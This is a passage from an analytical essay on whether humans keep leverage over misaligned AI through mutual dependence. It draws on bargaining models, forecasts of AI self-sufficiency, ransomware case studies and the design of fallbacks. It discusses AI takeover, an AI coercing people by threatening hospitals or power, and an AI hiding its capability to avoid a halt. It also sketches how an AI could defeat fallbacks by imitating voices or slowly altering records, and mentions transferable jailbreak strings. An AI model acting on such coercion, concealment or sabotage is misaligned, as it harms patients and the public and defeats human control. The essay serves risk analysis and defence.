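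This argument about extinction has some force even for people who worry about AI takeover. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, agrees that AI systems would have to be able to sustain themselves before they killed everyone, or they would stop working too. But the argument assumes that an AI understands what it needs and plans accordingly. Richards and colleagues themselves grant that a flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill a great many people by accident.

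The comparison with oxygen also offers limited reassurance. People know they need plants for oxygen but have still cleared vast areas of forest, because they can lose many trees before anyone runs short of air. An AI could likewise severely damage hospitals and banks while leaving alone the power stations and chip factories it needs.

The objection therefore does more to rule out total destruction than threats. A threat to black out a country is hard to believe from an AI that runs on that country's electricity, which lowers r, the chance of damage after a refusal, in the yielding condition. A threat to stop one hospital group's prescriptions is easier to believe, because carrying it out would not cut the AI's own power. An AI in secret control would have reason to keep the power stations and factories working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep robust control while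 still needing people for important physical tasks.

An AI might also get people to build what it lacks. Richards and colleagues argue that people should learn to resist manipulation by AI, just as they learn to spot fraudulent emails. This would help against deception, but an AI with money might not need to deceive anyone, since companies already build data centres for AI to make a profit.

What each side needs from the other also depends on how long a dispute lasts. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing data centres could probably run for years, losing a few machines at a time. If the electricity failed, they would stop once their batteries and generators ran out. In a week-long dispute, people's leverage therefore comes from electricity, cooling and network connections, and hardly at all from chip factories. Cutting off these services may also hurt people, because the same data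 centre may run a hospital's email, and that makes them less willing to shut it down.

Mutualism can survive between very unequal partners. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate but have no incentive to. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. How much mutual dependence should reassure people therefore depends on how long it lasts.

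### How soon AI could sustain itself

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how long AI systems will need people. Cotra helped investigate OpenAI's agents for METR, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Both use Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which is AI systems that could still run their own power stations, mines, factories and robots, and keep making more copies of themselves, if every human died.

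Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He also gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. The technology needed no breakthrough, so he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits held them back.

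He thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the robots' main weakness is probably in their "brains". If so, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful.

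How long it would take to build enough robots depends on how many are needed. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after 10 years and 160 million after 14. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this rate would fit her forecast. Lee is thinking of 100 million to a billion, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get there from a working prototype, which he says nobody has yet.

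These totals also assume that the robots don't break down. If a robot works 40 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 10 hours, repairs use up a quarter of the robots' labour. If each repair takes 40 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. Today human technicians do the repairs, so a company can profit from robots that could never keep themselves running.

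They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because they need more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing staff would speed up the factories much, since they have probably automated most routine tasks already.

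Robots may not be the only way for AI to stop needing people. Cotra doesn't want to rule out that a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Much of the gap between their forecasts comes from disagreement about how much AI would speed up the engineering, and delivery robots are poor evidence about that.

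A weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency may matter more for threats and quiet control. Cotra suggests one in which an AI population needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee expects something like this at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, but with far more people, probably tens of millions. If the AI needs a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the work that robots can't. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement.

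Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group that it had coerced or that wanted to help. The other eight billion people would then lose most of their leverage, even though AI would still depend on humans. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it needs. Until someone does, both forecasts are largely guesses.

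### A model of the bargain

Mohseni (November 2026) asks whether people would be better off than they were before AI as long as AI needs them. In the model, humanity and AI are two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | People's share of the resources; the AI gets 1 − x | Depends on the bargain |
| s | How productive resources are in people's hands, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
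| x̄ | The sustaining share, which keeps human workers and institutions going | 0.1 |
| θ | The AI's independence, from 0 to 1: its productivity if people get less than x̄, as a fraction of its full productivity | Varies |
| κ | The AI's capability: its output per unit of resources | Makes no difference here |
| δ | The fraction of their payoff before AI that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.1 or 0.3 |
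| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| α | The AI's alignment: how much weight it gives to people's payoff | 0 |

People's payoff from a share x is:

**1 − e^(−sx)**

Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. With AI, they get the same payoff when sx equals 1, so they need a share of 1/s. In the example, AI has made resources five times as productive, so that share is 0.2.

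The AI in the example cares only about its own output (α = 0). If it keeps everything, it produces κθ. If it cooperates and gives people at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people beat their old position only if x is more than 1/s. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

**θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)**

In the example, θ must be below 0.8. The AI's capability cancels out because it raises output equally with and without people. An AI could become a thousand times more capable and still have reason to pay people well, as long as it needed them as much as before.

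This condition says only that a good bargain exists. To predict the actual bargain, Mohseni uses a standard formula from game theory. The parties choose the share that maximises:

**(people's gain)^(1−p) × (AI's gain)^p**

Each side measures its gain against what it would get if bargaining failed, which for people is (1 − δ) × 0.63. Solving the equations with δ = 0.3 gives these results.

| AI's independence (θ) | People's share at equal bargaining power (p = 0.5) | People's payoff at equal power | People's payoff if the AI has all the power (p = 1) |
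|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | No agreement | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With equal bargaining power, people do well while the AI needs them, but by the time θ reaches about 0.7 they are no longer better off than they were before AI. The last column, where the AI has all the bargaining power, is stronger evidence against the mutual-dependence objection. The AI can make a final offer that is barely better for people than no deal, and they end up below 0.63 even if it depends on them heavily. Mohseni uses "bargaining power" to cover advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make firm commitments.

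If θ passes the limit, people can still protect themselves if they are able to harm the AI in a conflict. γ measures that harm as a share of the AI's full output. Suppose θ is 0.9. People's cooperation is then worth only 0.1 to the AI, less than the 0.2 they need. If they could also destroy 15 per cent of its full output (γ = 0.15), their total leverage would be 0.25, enough for an acceptable bargain. But the AI would then be better off without people, so the relationship would rest on deterrence rather than mutual benefit. If the AI's output grew tenfold and the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to 0.015.

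### Where people's dependence on AI enters

The model has no separate symbol for people's dependence on AI. It fits most naturally in δ, though this is an interpretation. Mohseni attributes δ to fighting, or to competition in which AI takes land, energy and materials from people. But people who rely on AI would also lose something if it stopped working for them. For example, a hospital that had dismissed its triage nurses would be worse off than before AI until it had trained new ones.

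If the AI has all the bargaining power and still needs people, their payoff is whichever is larger, what they would get without a deal or what the sustaining share gives them:

**max((1 − δ) × 0.63, 1 − e^(−s x̄))**

In the example, the second term is 0.39. If δ is 0.1, people get about 0.57. If they come to depend more on AI and δ rises to 0.3, they get 0.44, although the AI is no more capable and needs them just as much. Once δ passes about 0.38, their payoff stays at 0.39, because the AI has to keep its workers and their institutions going. If the AI no longer needed them, their payoff would keep falling as δ rose, reaching 0.06 when δ is 0.9.

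Some decisions weaken people's position by raising both θ and δ. If a power company replaced its operators with AI, the AI would need people less (a higher θ), and after some years few people would be able to run the station without it (a higher δ). Replacing triage nurses with AI would raise only δ, because data centres don't need nurses to run.

People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. If their payoff is 0.83 now and they expect 0.44 once the AI is more independent, they would do better to halt its development and keep the 0.83. Yet both sides would gain if a more capable AI could reliably promise to let people keep their 35 per cent share, because it would still produce more for itself. Mohseni doubts that people could enforce such a promise later against an AI that might outthink them. The threat of a halt also gives a highly capable AI, even an aligned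 one, a reason to hide its ability, so people might not be able to rely on tests to decide when to act.

### Who holds the chokepoint

Even when AI depends heavily on people, most of them may have no leverage over it. Mohseni proves this for an input that several identical groups can supply. Each group underbids the others to win the AI's business, until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. If any of ten firms could repair a data centre, for example, no single firm could demand much for the repairs, even if the AI could not keep running without them. Suppliers have leverage only if nobody can undercut them, either because one supplier is the only source of something the AI needs or because suppliers act together, for example through a union or a government.

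TSMC may have leverage of this kind, if Cotra is right that it limits how many AI chips the world can make. But TSMC would decide how to use that leverage, perhaps under pressure from governments, and a hospital patient in another country might gain nothing. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5 per cent of the population who control what the AI needs stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. By θ = 0.5, everyone else is better off only if the AI cares strongly about people. The size of this gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose, so the calculation only illustrates how unevenly people could share the leverage.

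The same reasoning applies when AI is the supplier. A hospital that can choose between several independent triage tools is like the AI with ten repair firms, and none of the tools can extract much from the hospital. This agrees with Emerson's account and weakens the argument from dependence wherever customers can switch easily.

Competition between suppliers may not remove an AI's leverage in two cases. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or several AIs that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party, so ten products built on the same model may amount to one supplier. Real customers also need time to switch, whereas suppliers in the economic model can undercut each other at once. A triage tool with many competitors could still have leverage for the few days it takes a hospital to install another.

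### Institutions that serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea from individual bargains to whole societies. People steer governments and markets deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But these institutions also serve people because neither can run without them. States need taxes, workers and soldiers, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. These needs gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Companies supply coffee to people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because other companies need their work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

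If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

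The claim about taxes has some support from research on oil states, cited by Mohseni, suggesting that governments are less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Votes and laws can therefore protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least for a while. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues propose is plausible, but it hasn't been tested directly because nobody has seen how institutions behave when they need hardly anyone.

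### How much the assumptions matter

Mohseni's main model treats all AI as one party, which it isn't today. Competition between AIs for people's work would raise people's share, but it wouldn't make AI need more human help. The share could therefore rise only to 1 − θ, where the winning AI gains nothing from the deal. At θ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1, half of what people need in the example.

Some AIs might care about people even if others didn't. Mohseni models this by assuming that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned AI leaves people 20 per cent of its resources, a misaligned one leaves them nothing, and monitors take half the resources of any misaligned AI they catch. The misaligned AIs spread unless the monitors catch at least 40 per cent of them. For now, developers and customers decide which models to copy, and they often have reasons to drop one that misbehaves.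 Mohseni counts dropping a model as a sanction too, so the result depends on whether developers and customers would notice the misbehaviour.

Under the assumption of insatiable goals, the more capable an AI is, the more value it gets from each extra unit of resources, compared with what people would get from it. The limit on θ doesn't depend on this assumption, but Mohseni needs it to claim that a fully independent AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned to leave people better off than before AI. In the example, α would have to be at least 0.76 if κ is 10, and at least 0.997 if κ is 1,000, though the exact values depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. If the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, the required α was between 0.9 and 0.9999 in 42 per cent of them, but if it didn't, the required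 α was always below 0.9.

The model also assumes that independence rises with capability, and Cotra and Lee's debate shows how uncertain that is. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, suggests measuring independence by how far an industry's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major industry so far, it would fall by 100 per cent, which corresponds to a θ of zero, because even the best tractors would just sit in the field. In 2026 Cotra thought AI was close to making some progress in AI research without people, but she expected this to come later for chips and power stations. AI could therefore become brilliant at research while θ for its physical needs stayed near zero, and if Lee is right, this could last for decades.

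Such a delay would help people less if the AI's bargaining power grew in the meantime. In Mohseni's illustrative scenario, the AI's bargaining power and independence both rise steadily with its capability. Exchange stops protecting people 27 per cent of the way along the capability range, because the AI bargains too well, whereas its independence does not pass the limit until 63 per cent. Mohseni chose these curves, so the percentages are not predictions. A single number for θ also leaves out time, since an AI may be able to run without human help for a week but not for a year.

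Matthew Barnett drew the opposite conclusion about AI independence in 2024. According to Mohseni, he argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who only want to consume can be satisfied with few resources, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching people's resources, because people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed (δ = 0) and would keep what they had before AI. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist that.

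Barnett's reply works best for people who could manage without AI. For people who depended on it, δ would be above zero even if the AI had no wish to harm them or take anything from them. An AI that lost interest in handling a hospital's prescriptions could hurt patients just by stopping, unless the staff had another way to prescribe.

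## Whether fallbacks and variety remove the vulnerability

A hospital that loses its prescribing system can keep prescribing only if its staff have another method. According to premise 5, people could not put such substitutes in place in time. The quickest substitute is usually an older method, such as paper charts or a hand-operated switch, but it works only if someone has kept it ready.

### What a fallback needs

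Working without the usual system requires information that can be read offline, equipment that runs without the network, and people who know the manual method and have practiced it. All of these tend to decay unnoticed because nobody needs them while the main system works.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with plants in 40 countries, discovered several such gaps on 19 March 2019, when ransomware locked its computers. It had automated some machines so thoroughly that no current employee had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Engineers had also removed too many manual controls, and the company has since concluded that it makes sense to restore some. Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack, but not for one that affected nearly every business area at once.

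After the cyber-attack on Hydro, most of its factories could still run their machines but had lost their order books, so staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, worked almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday, and the attack came early on a Tuesday. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a team in Hamburg that had printed lists of 16,000 spare parts months before as part of its emergency plan. Printed information goes out of date at very different rates, though, so a list of spare parts may be good for a year while a list of patients' medicines can be dangerous after a day.

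Hospitals also depend on equipment that a plan for lost records would not cover. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and searched health forums on Reddit. Besides patient records, attacks had disabled telephones, pagers, anaesthetic machines and fetal monitors. Some forum posts described electronic door locks that kept staff from giving life-saving treatment. Such posts are hard to verify and can't show how often these failures happen, but they give hospitals a useful list of things to check.

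A fallback may also deplete a limited supply. In June 2024, ransomware stopped much of the work of Synnovis, which tests blood for several large London hospitals. Doctors who could not quickly match patients' blood used type O, which most patients can safely receive, and within days England's blood service was appealing for donors.

### Electricity and aluminium by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distributors used the companies' control systems to open breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The operators took the control systems offline, sent engineers to the substations, and restored power by hand within six hours. More than two months later, they were still working the breakers manually because the intruders had ruined the devices that carried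 remote commands.

The Ukrainian case is strong evidence that a manual fallback can work against a deliberate attack, but the attack was small. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) notes that the blackout affected only a small share of Ukraine's consumers and that the companies' operations remained constrained afterwards. Staffing could be the limit in a larger attack. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 workers at 40 hours each. At that rate, 50 substations would need 210 people and 5,000 would need 21,000, and few companies keep that many trained staff in reserve.

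At Hydro, the division that shapes aluminium into components suffered most. Two days after the attack, it was running at 50 per cent of capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reports that a week later the division's three main units were at 80 to 85 per cent, but its building products unit was only at 40 to 50 per cent. The company's other business areas ran at normal speed, some of them with more manual work. Most of the group worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks.

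Manual production was expensive. Hydro put the total cost of the attack at about 800 million kroner, and Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* estimated it at roughly $71 million. AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* gave an early estimate of 300 to 350 million kroner for the first full week, about two fifths of Hydro's total. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. Its security chief said paying would not have removed the intruders, so their promise was worth little to him, and the factories could operate without it.

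### Patients during ransomware attacks

Hospitals can't judge a fallback by output alone, because patients may die even if the wards stay open. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25 per cent, depending on the type of care, and recovered within two to three weeks.

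| Case | Time without normal systems | Output or service |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity distributors, 2015 | More than two months | Supply restored within six hours |
| Hydro's three main component units, 2019 | Six to eight weeks for most of the group | 80 to 85% after nine days |
| Hydro's building products unit, 2019 | Same | Almost none after a week, 40 to 50% after nine days |
| US hospitals, 2016 to 2021 | Varied widely | 75 to 83% of normal patient numbers in the first week |

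Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points relative to the other hospitals. The rise was 1.2 points when McGlave and colleagues used hospitals attacked later as the comparison. That is about 8 to 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The first estimate could be chance (P = 0.07), but the increase was larger in the most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if the attacks caused it. The final version of the study gives a relative increase of 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

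The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients may therefore have died only days or weeks earlier than they would have, or stayed in hospital to die when they would normally have gone home. The estimate may also be too imprecise to show a rise. The attacks probably killed people, but the number is much less certain than the headline percentage suggests.

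British evidence from the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day, but it detected no increase in deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a mortality index about 7 points higher for the whole of 2017. A disruption of about a week is unlikely to have caused that difference, and hospitals that had neglected their computers may well have had other problems too.

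Much of the protection in these cases came from neighbouring hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals nearby took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, with no rise in their own patients' mortality. But the American Hospital Association (2023) reports that two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021. Straw and colleagues cite a fall from 40 to 4.5 per cent in cardiac arrest survival at neighbouring hospitals. The lower figure probably rests on very few patients, since one survivor among 22 gives 4.5 per cent.

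Studies of attacks on single hospital groups probably understate the harm that an attack on a whole region would do, because neighbouring hospitals would no longer be able to help.

### Using more than one cloud

An organisation can also protect itself by running its services on two clouds. In the stronger design, both handle users all the time, and if one fails, the other takes over its share. In the cheaper design, the second cloud holds copies of the data and starts work only when needed. Starting it may take hours, and the copies may turn out to be out of date.

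Either design can fail if its systems depend on a shared component. IÉSEG's *Cloud tech outages*, a commentary from a French business school, notes that many of Amazon's cloud customers also use Amazon for backup, monitoring or login, so the tools for switching over can fail with the service. Two clouds may also share a DNS supplier, an administrator's password or the customer's own faulty program. Suppose each cloud fails on 1 per cent of days, a login service that both need fails on 0.1 per cent, and these failures are independent. Adding a second cloud cuts the share of days without service from 1.1 to 0.11 per cent. A third lowers it only to about 0.1 per cent, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the login service.

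Copies of a system kept with the same provider can be lost together. In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The fund had duplicated its systems in two places, but the deletion removed both copies. UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which helped it recover, but members could not log in for about a week.

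A second supplier therefore helps most if the organisation has practised moving to it. Commuri warns that a government may look diversified on paper and still be unable to move its systems in an emergency. He recommends testing the exit procedure regularly, which would reveal a shared login far more reliably than reviewing a list of contracts.

### Different programs with the same mistakes

Engineers have long hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail at different times, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million test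 cases.

On average, each program failed in only 0.07 per cent of cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas about 126 would have been expected if their failures had been independent. In a few cases, eight programs failed together. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Variety still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about one nineteenth as often as a single average version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail less than one six-hundredth as often, so an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

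AI models seem to have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options per question, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. This is worrying because a hospital would want both its main model and its backup to be among the best.

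Correlated errors weaken a second model much more as a check on the first than as a replacement for it. Suppose a hospital uses one triage tool to check another, and each misjudges 5 per cent of patients. If their errors are independent, both misjudge one patient in 400. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both misjudge one in 40. But if the first tool has stopped working, the hospital just needs another that is good enough, and it hardly matters if the two make similar mistakes.

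Similar mistakes in exams don't prove that models would misbehave together, and Zhang and colleagues found that different developers' models behaved very differently. But the same attack may work on several of them. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues designed strings of text that got past the safeguards of open-weight models, and the same strings often worked on commercial models too, although rarely on Anthropic's. A hospital should therefore test its backup model against any attack that worked on the first, and keep a way of working without either.

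### What governments require

Financial regulators have gone furthest in making such precautions mandatory. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist developer of AI models.

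Britain has also had rules for critical third parties to the financial sector since January 2025. The rules, which include yearly tests of how a supplier would cope with severe disruption, apply only to suppliers the Treasury has designated. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

For other organisations, much of the official guidance is voluntary. In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would operate without their computers and how they would rebuild them quickly. Officials recommended keeping these plans on paper. In December 2025, American, British, Australian and other agencies published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to make sure an AI can fail without disrupting essential work, and warn that staff may lose manual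 skills.

The European Union's AI Act will require that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, but this is of limited use if nobody can do the work without them. A water company, for example, could install a working off switch but have dismissed everyone who knew how to set the pumps by hand.

A plan that satisfies a regulator may never have been tested realistically, and companies rarely publish the results of such tests. There is clearer evidence that a few requirements work. Norwegian rules required Hydro to keep its hydropower systems separate from the company's other computers, and those power plants escaped the 2019 attack. American grid standards require operators to be able to replace the functions of a lost control centre within two hours, and to test this every year by running on the backup for at least two continuous hours. These tests show that operators can switch to the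 backup, but give little evidence of how staff would manage for two months, as the Ukrainian companies had to.

### Whether preparation is worth the cost

A single hospital may have little financial reason to prepare. McGlave and colleagues estimate that a ransomware attack costs an average American hospital $1.5 million in revenue, and about 4 per cent of hospitals suffered one in the six years they studied. The average loss per hospital was therefore:

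**0.04 / 6 × $1.5 million = $10,000 a year**

A fallback that prevented the whole loss would pay for itself only if it cost less than $10,000 a year, which would hardly cover one training day for a large staff. That figure leaves out repairs and legal costs, and attacks became more frequent during the period, so the true figure is probably higher.

It also leaves out harm to patients. If 200 people are in the hospital when an attack begins, the estimated rise in mortality implies roughly 1.5 to 2.4 extra deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $100,000 to $160,000 a year to the expected loss, at least ten times the lost revenue. There may be fewer extra deaths, since 30-day mortality did not rise, but the gap is large enough to justify requiring drills by law or funding them publicly. Another reason is that drills benefit neighbouring hospitals, which would otherwise have to take in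 the patients.

Drills can also do harm. In Sabien's example, a hospital's AI saves 100 extra lives a week, so switching it off for one day a month to keep staff in practice would lead to about 14 more deaths each time. A hospital like that should practise in simulations or on a few low-risk cases instead. Most current tools save far fewer lives, so an occasional day without them would do much less harm.

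Organisations can prepare fallbacks for their most urgent functions first. A hospital needs to prescribe medicines within the hour but can delay payroll. Some fallbacks don't require manual work. Sweden's central bank and the payments industry agreed to make offline card payments possible for food, medicine and fuel by July 2026, so that shoppers could keep paying during a disruption of up to seven days. This covers the period when a threat to stop payments would probably frighten people most.

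### An adversary that attacks the fallback

An intelligent attacker would try to disable the fallback as well as the system, as the intruders in Ukraine did. They flooded one company's call centre with calls for about three hours, so customers could not report blackouts. They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and wiped computers that staff needed for the recovery. Idaho National Laboratory thinks they may have first entered the networks 575 days before the blackout, which would have given them plenty of time to learn how the companies would respond.

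Ransomware attackers target backups for the same reason. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos, 94 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and 57 per cent of these attempts succeeded. Of the victims whose backups were damaged, 67 per cent paid to recover their data, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Organisations with poor backups may also have been weaker in other ways, so the backups may not explain the whole difference. The difference still fits the bargaining model, in which people yield more readily when they have no substitute.

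A capable AI could do more than these attackers. It might imitate a manager's voice on the telephone to send engineers to the wrong substation, or alter patients' records slowly so that even the printed copies were wrong. It could also attack neighbouring hospitals at the same time, or keep the attack going until the staff were exhausted. A fallback against such an adversary needs information that someone has checked against the patients or the equipment, and its own means of communication. Staff should also practise with the telephones switched off.

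Despite their preparation, the intruders in Ukraine could not stop engineers from closing the breakers by hand. An AI that works only through software would have the same difficulty unless it deceived the engineers or recruited people to obstruct them. It would also have to defeat many different local fallbacks. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of disabling the fallback at each of 100 hospitals. If the hospitals use different methods and the attempts are independent, about 20 can still prescribe and perhaps help the others. If all 100 use the same company's emergency system, there is an 80 per cent chance that none can prescribe.
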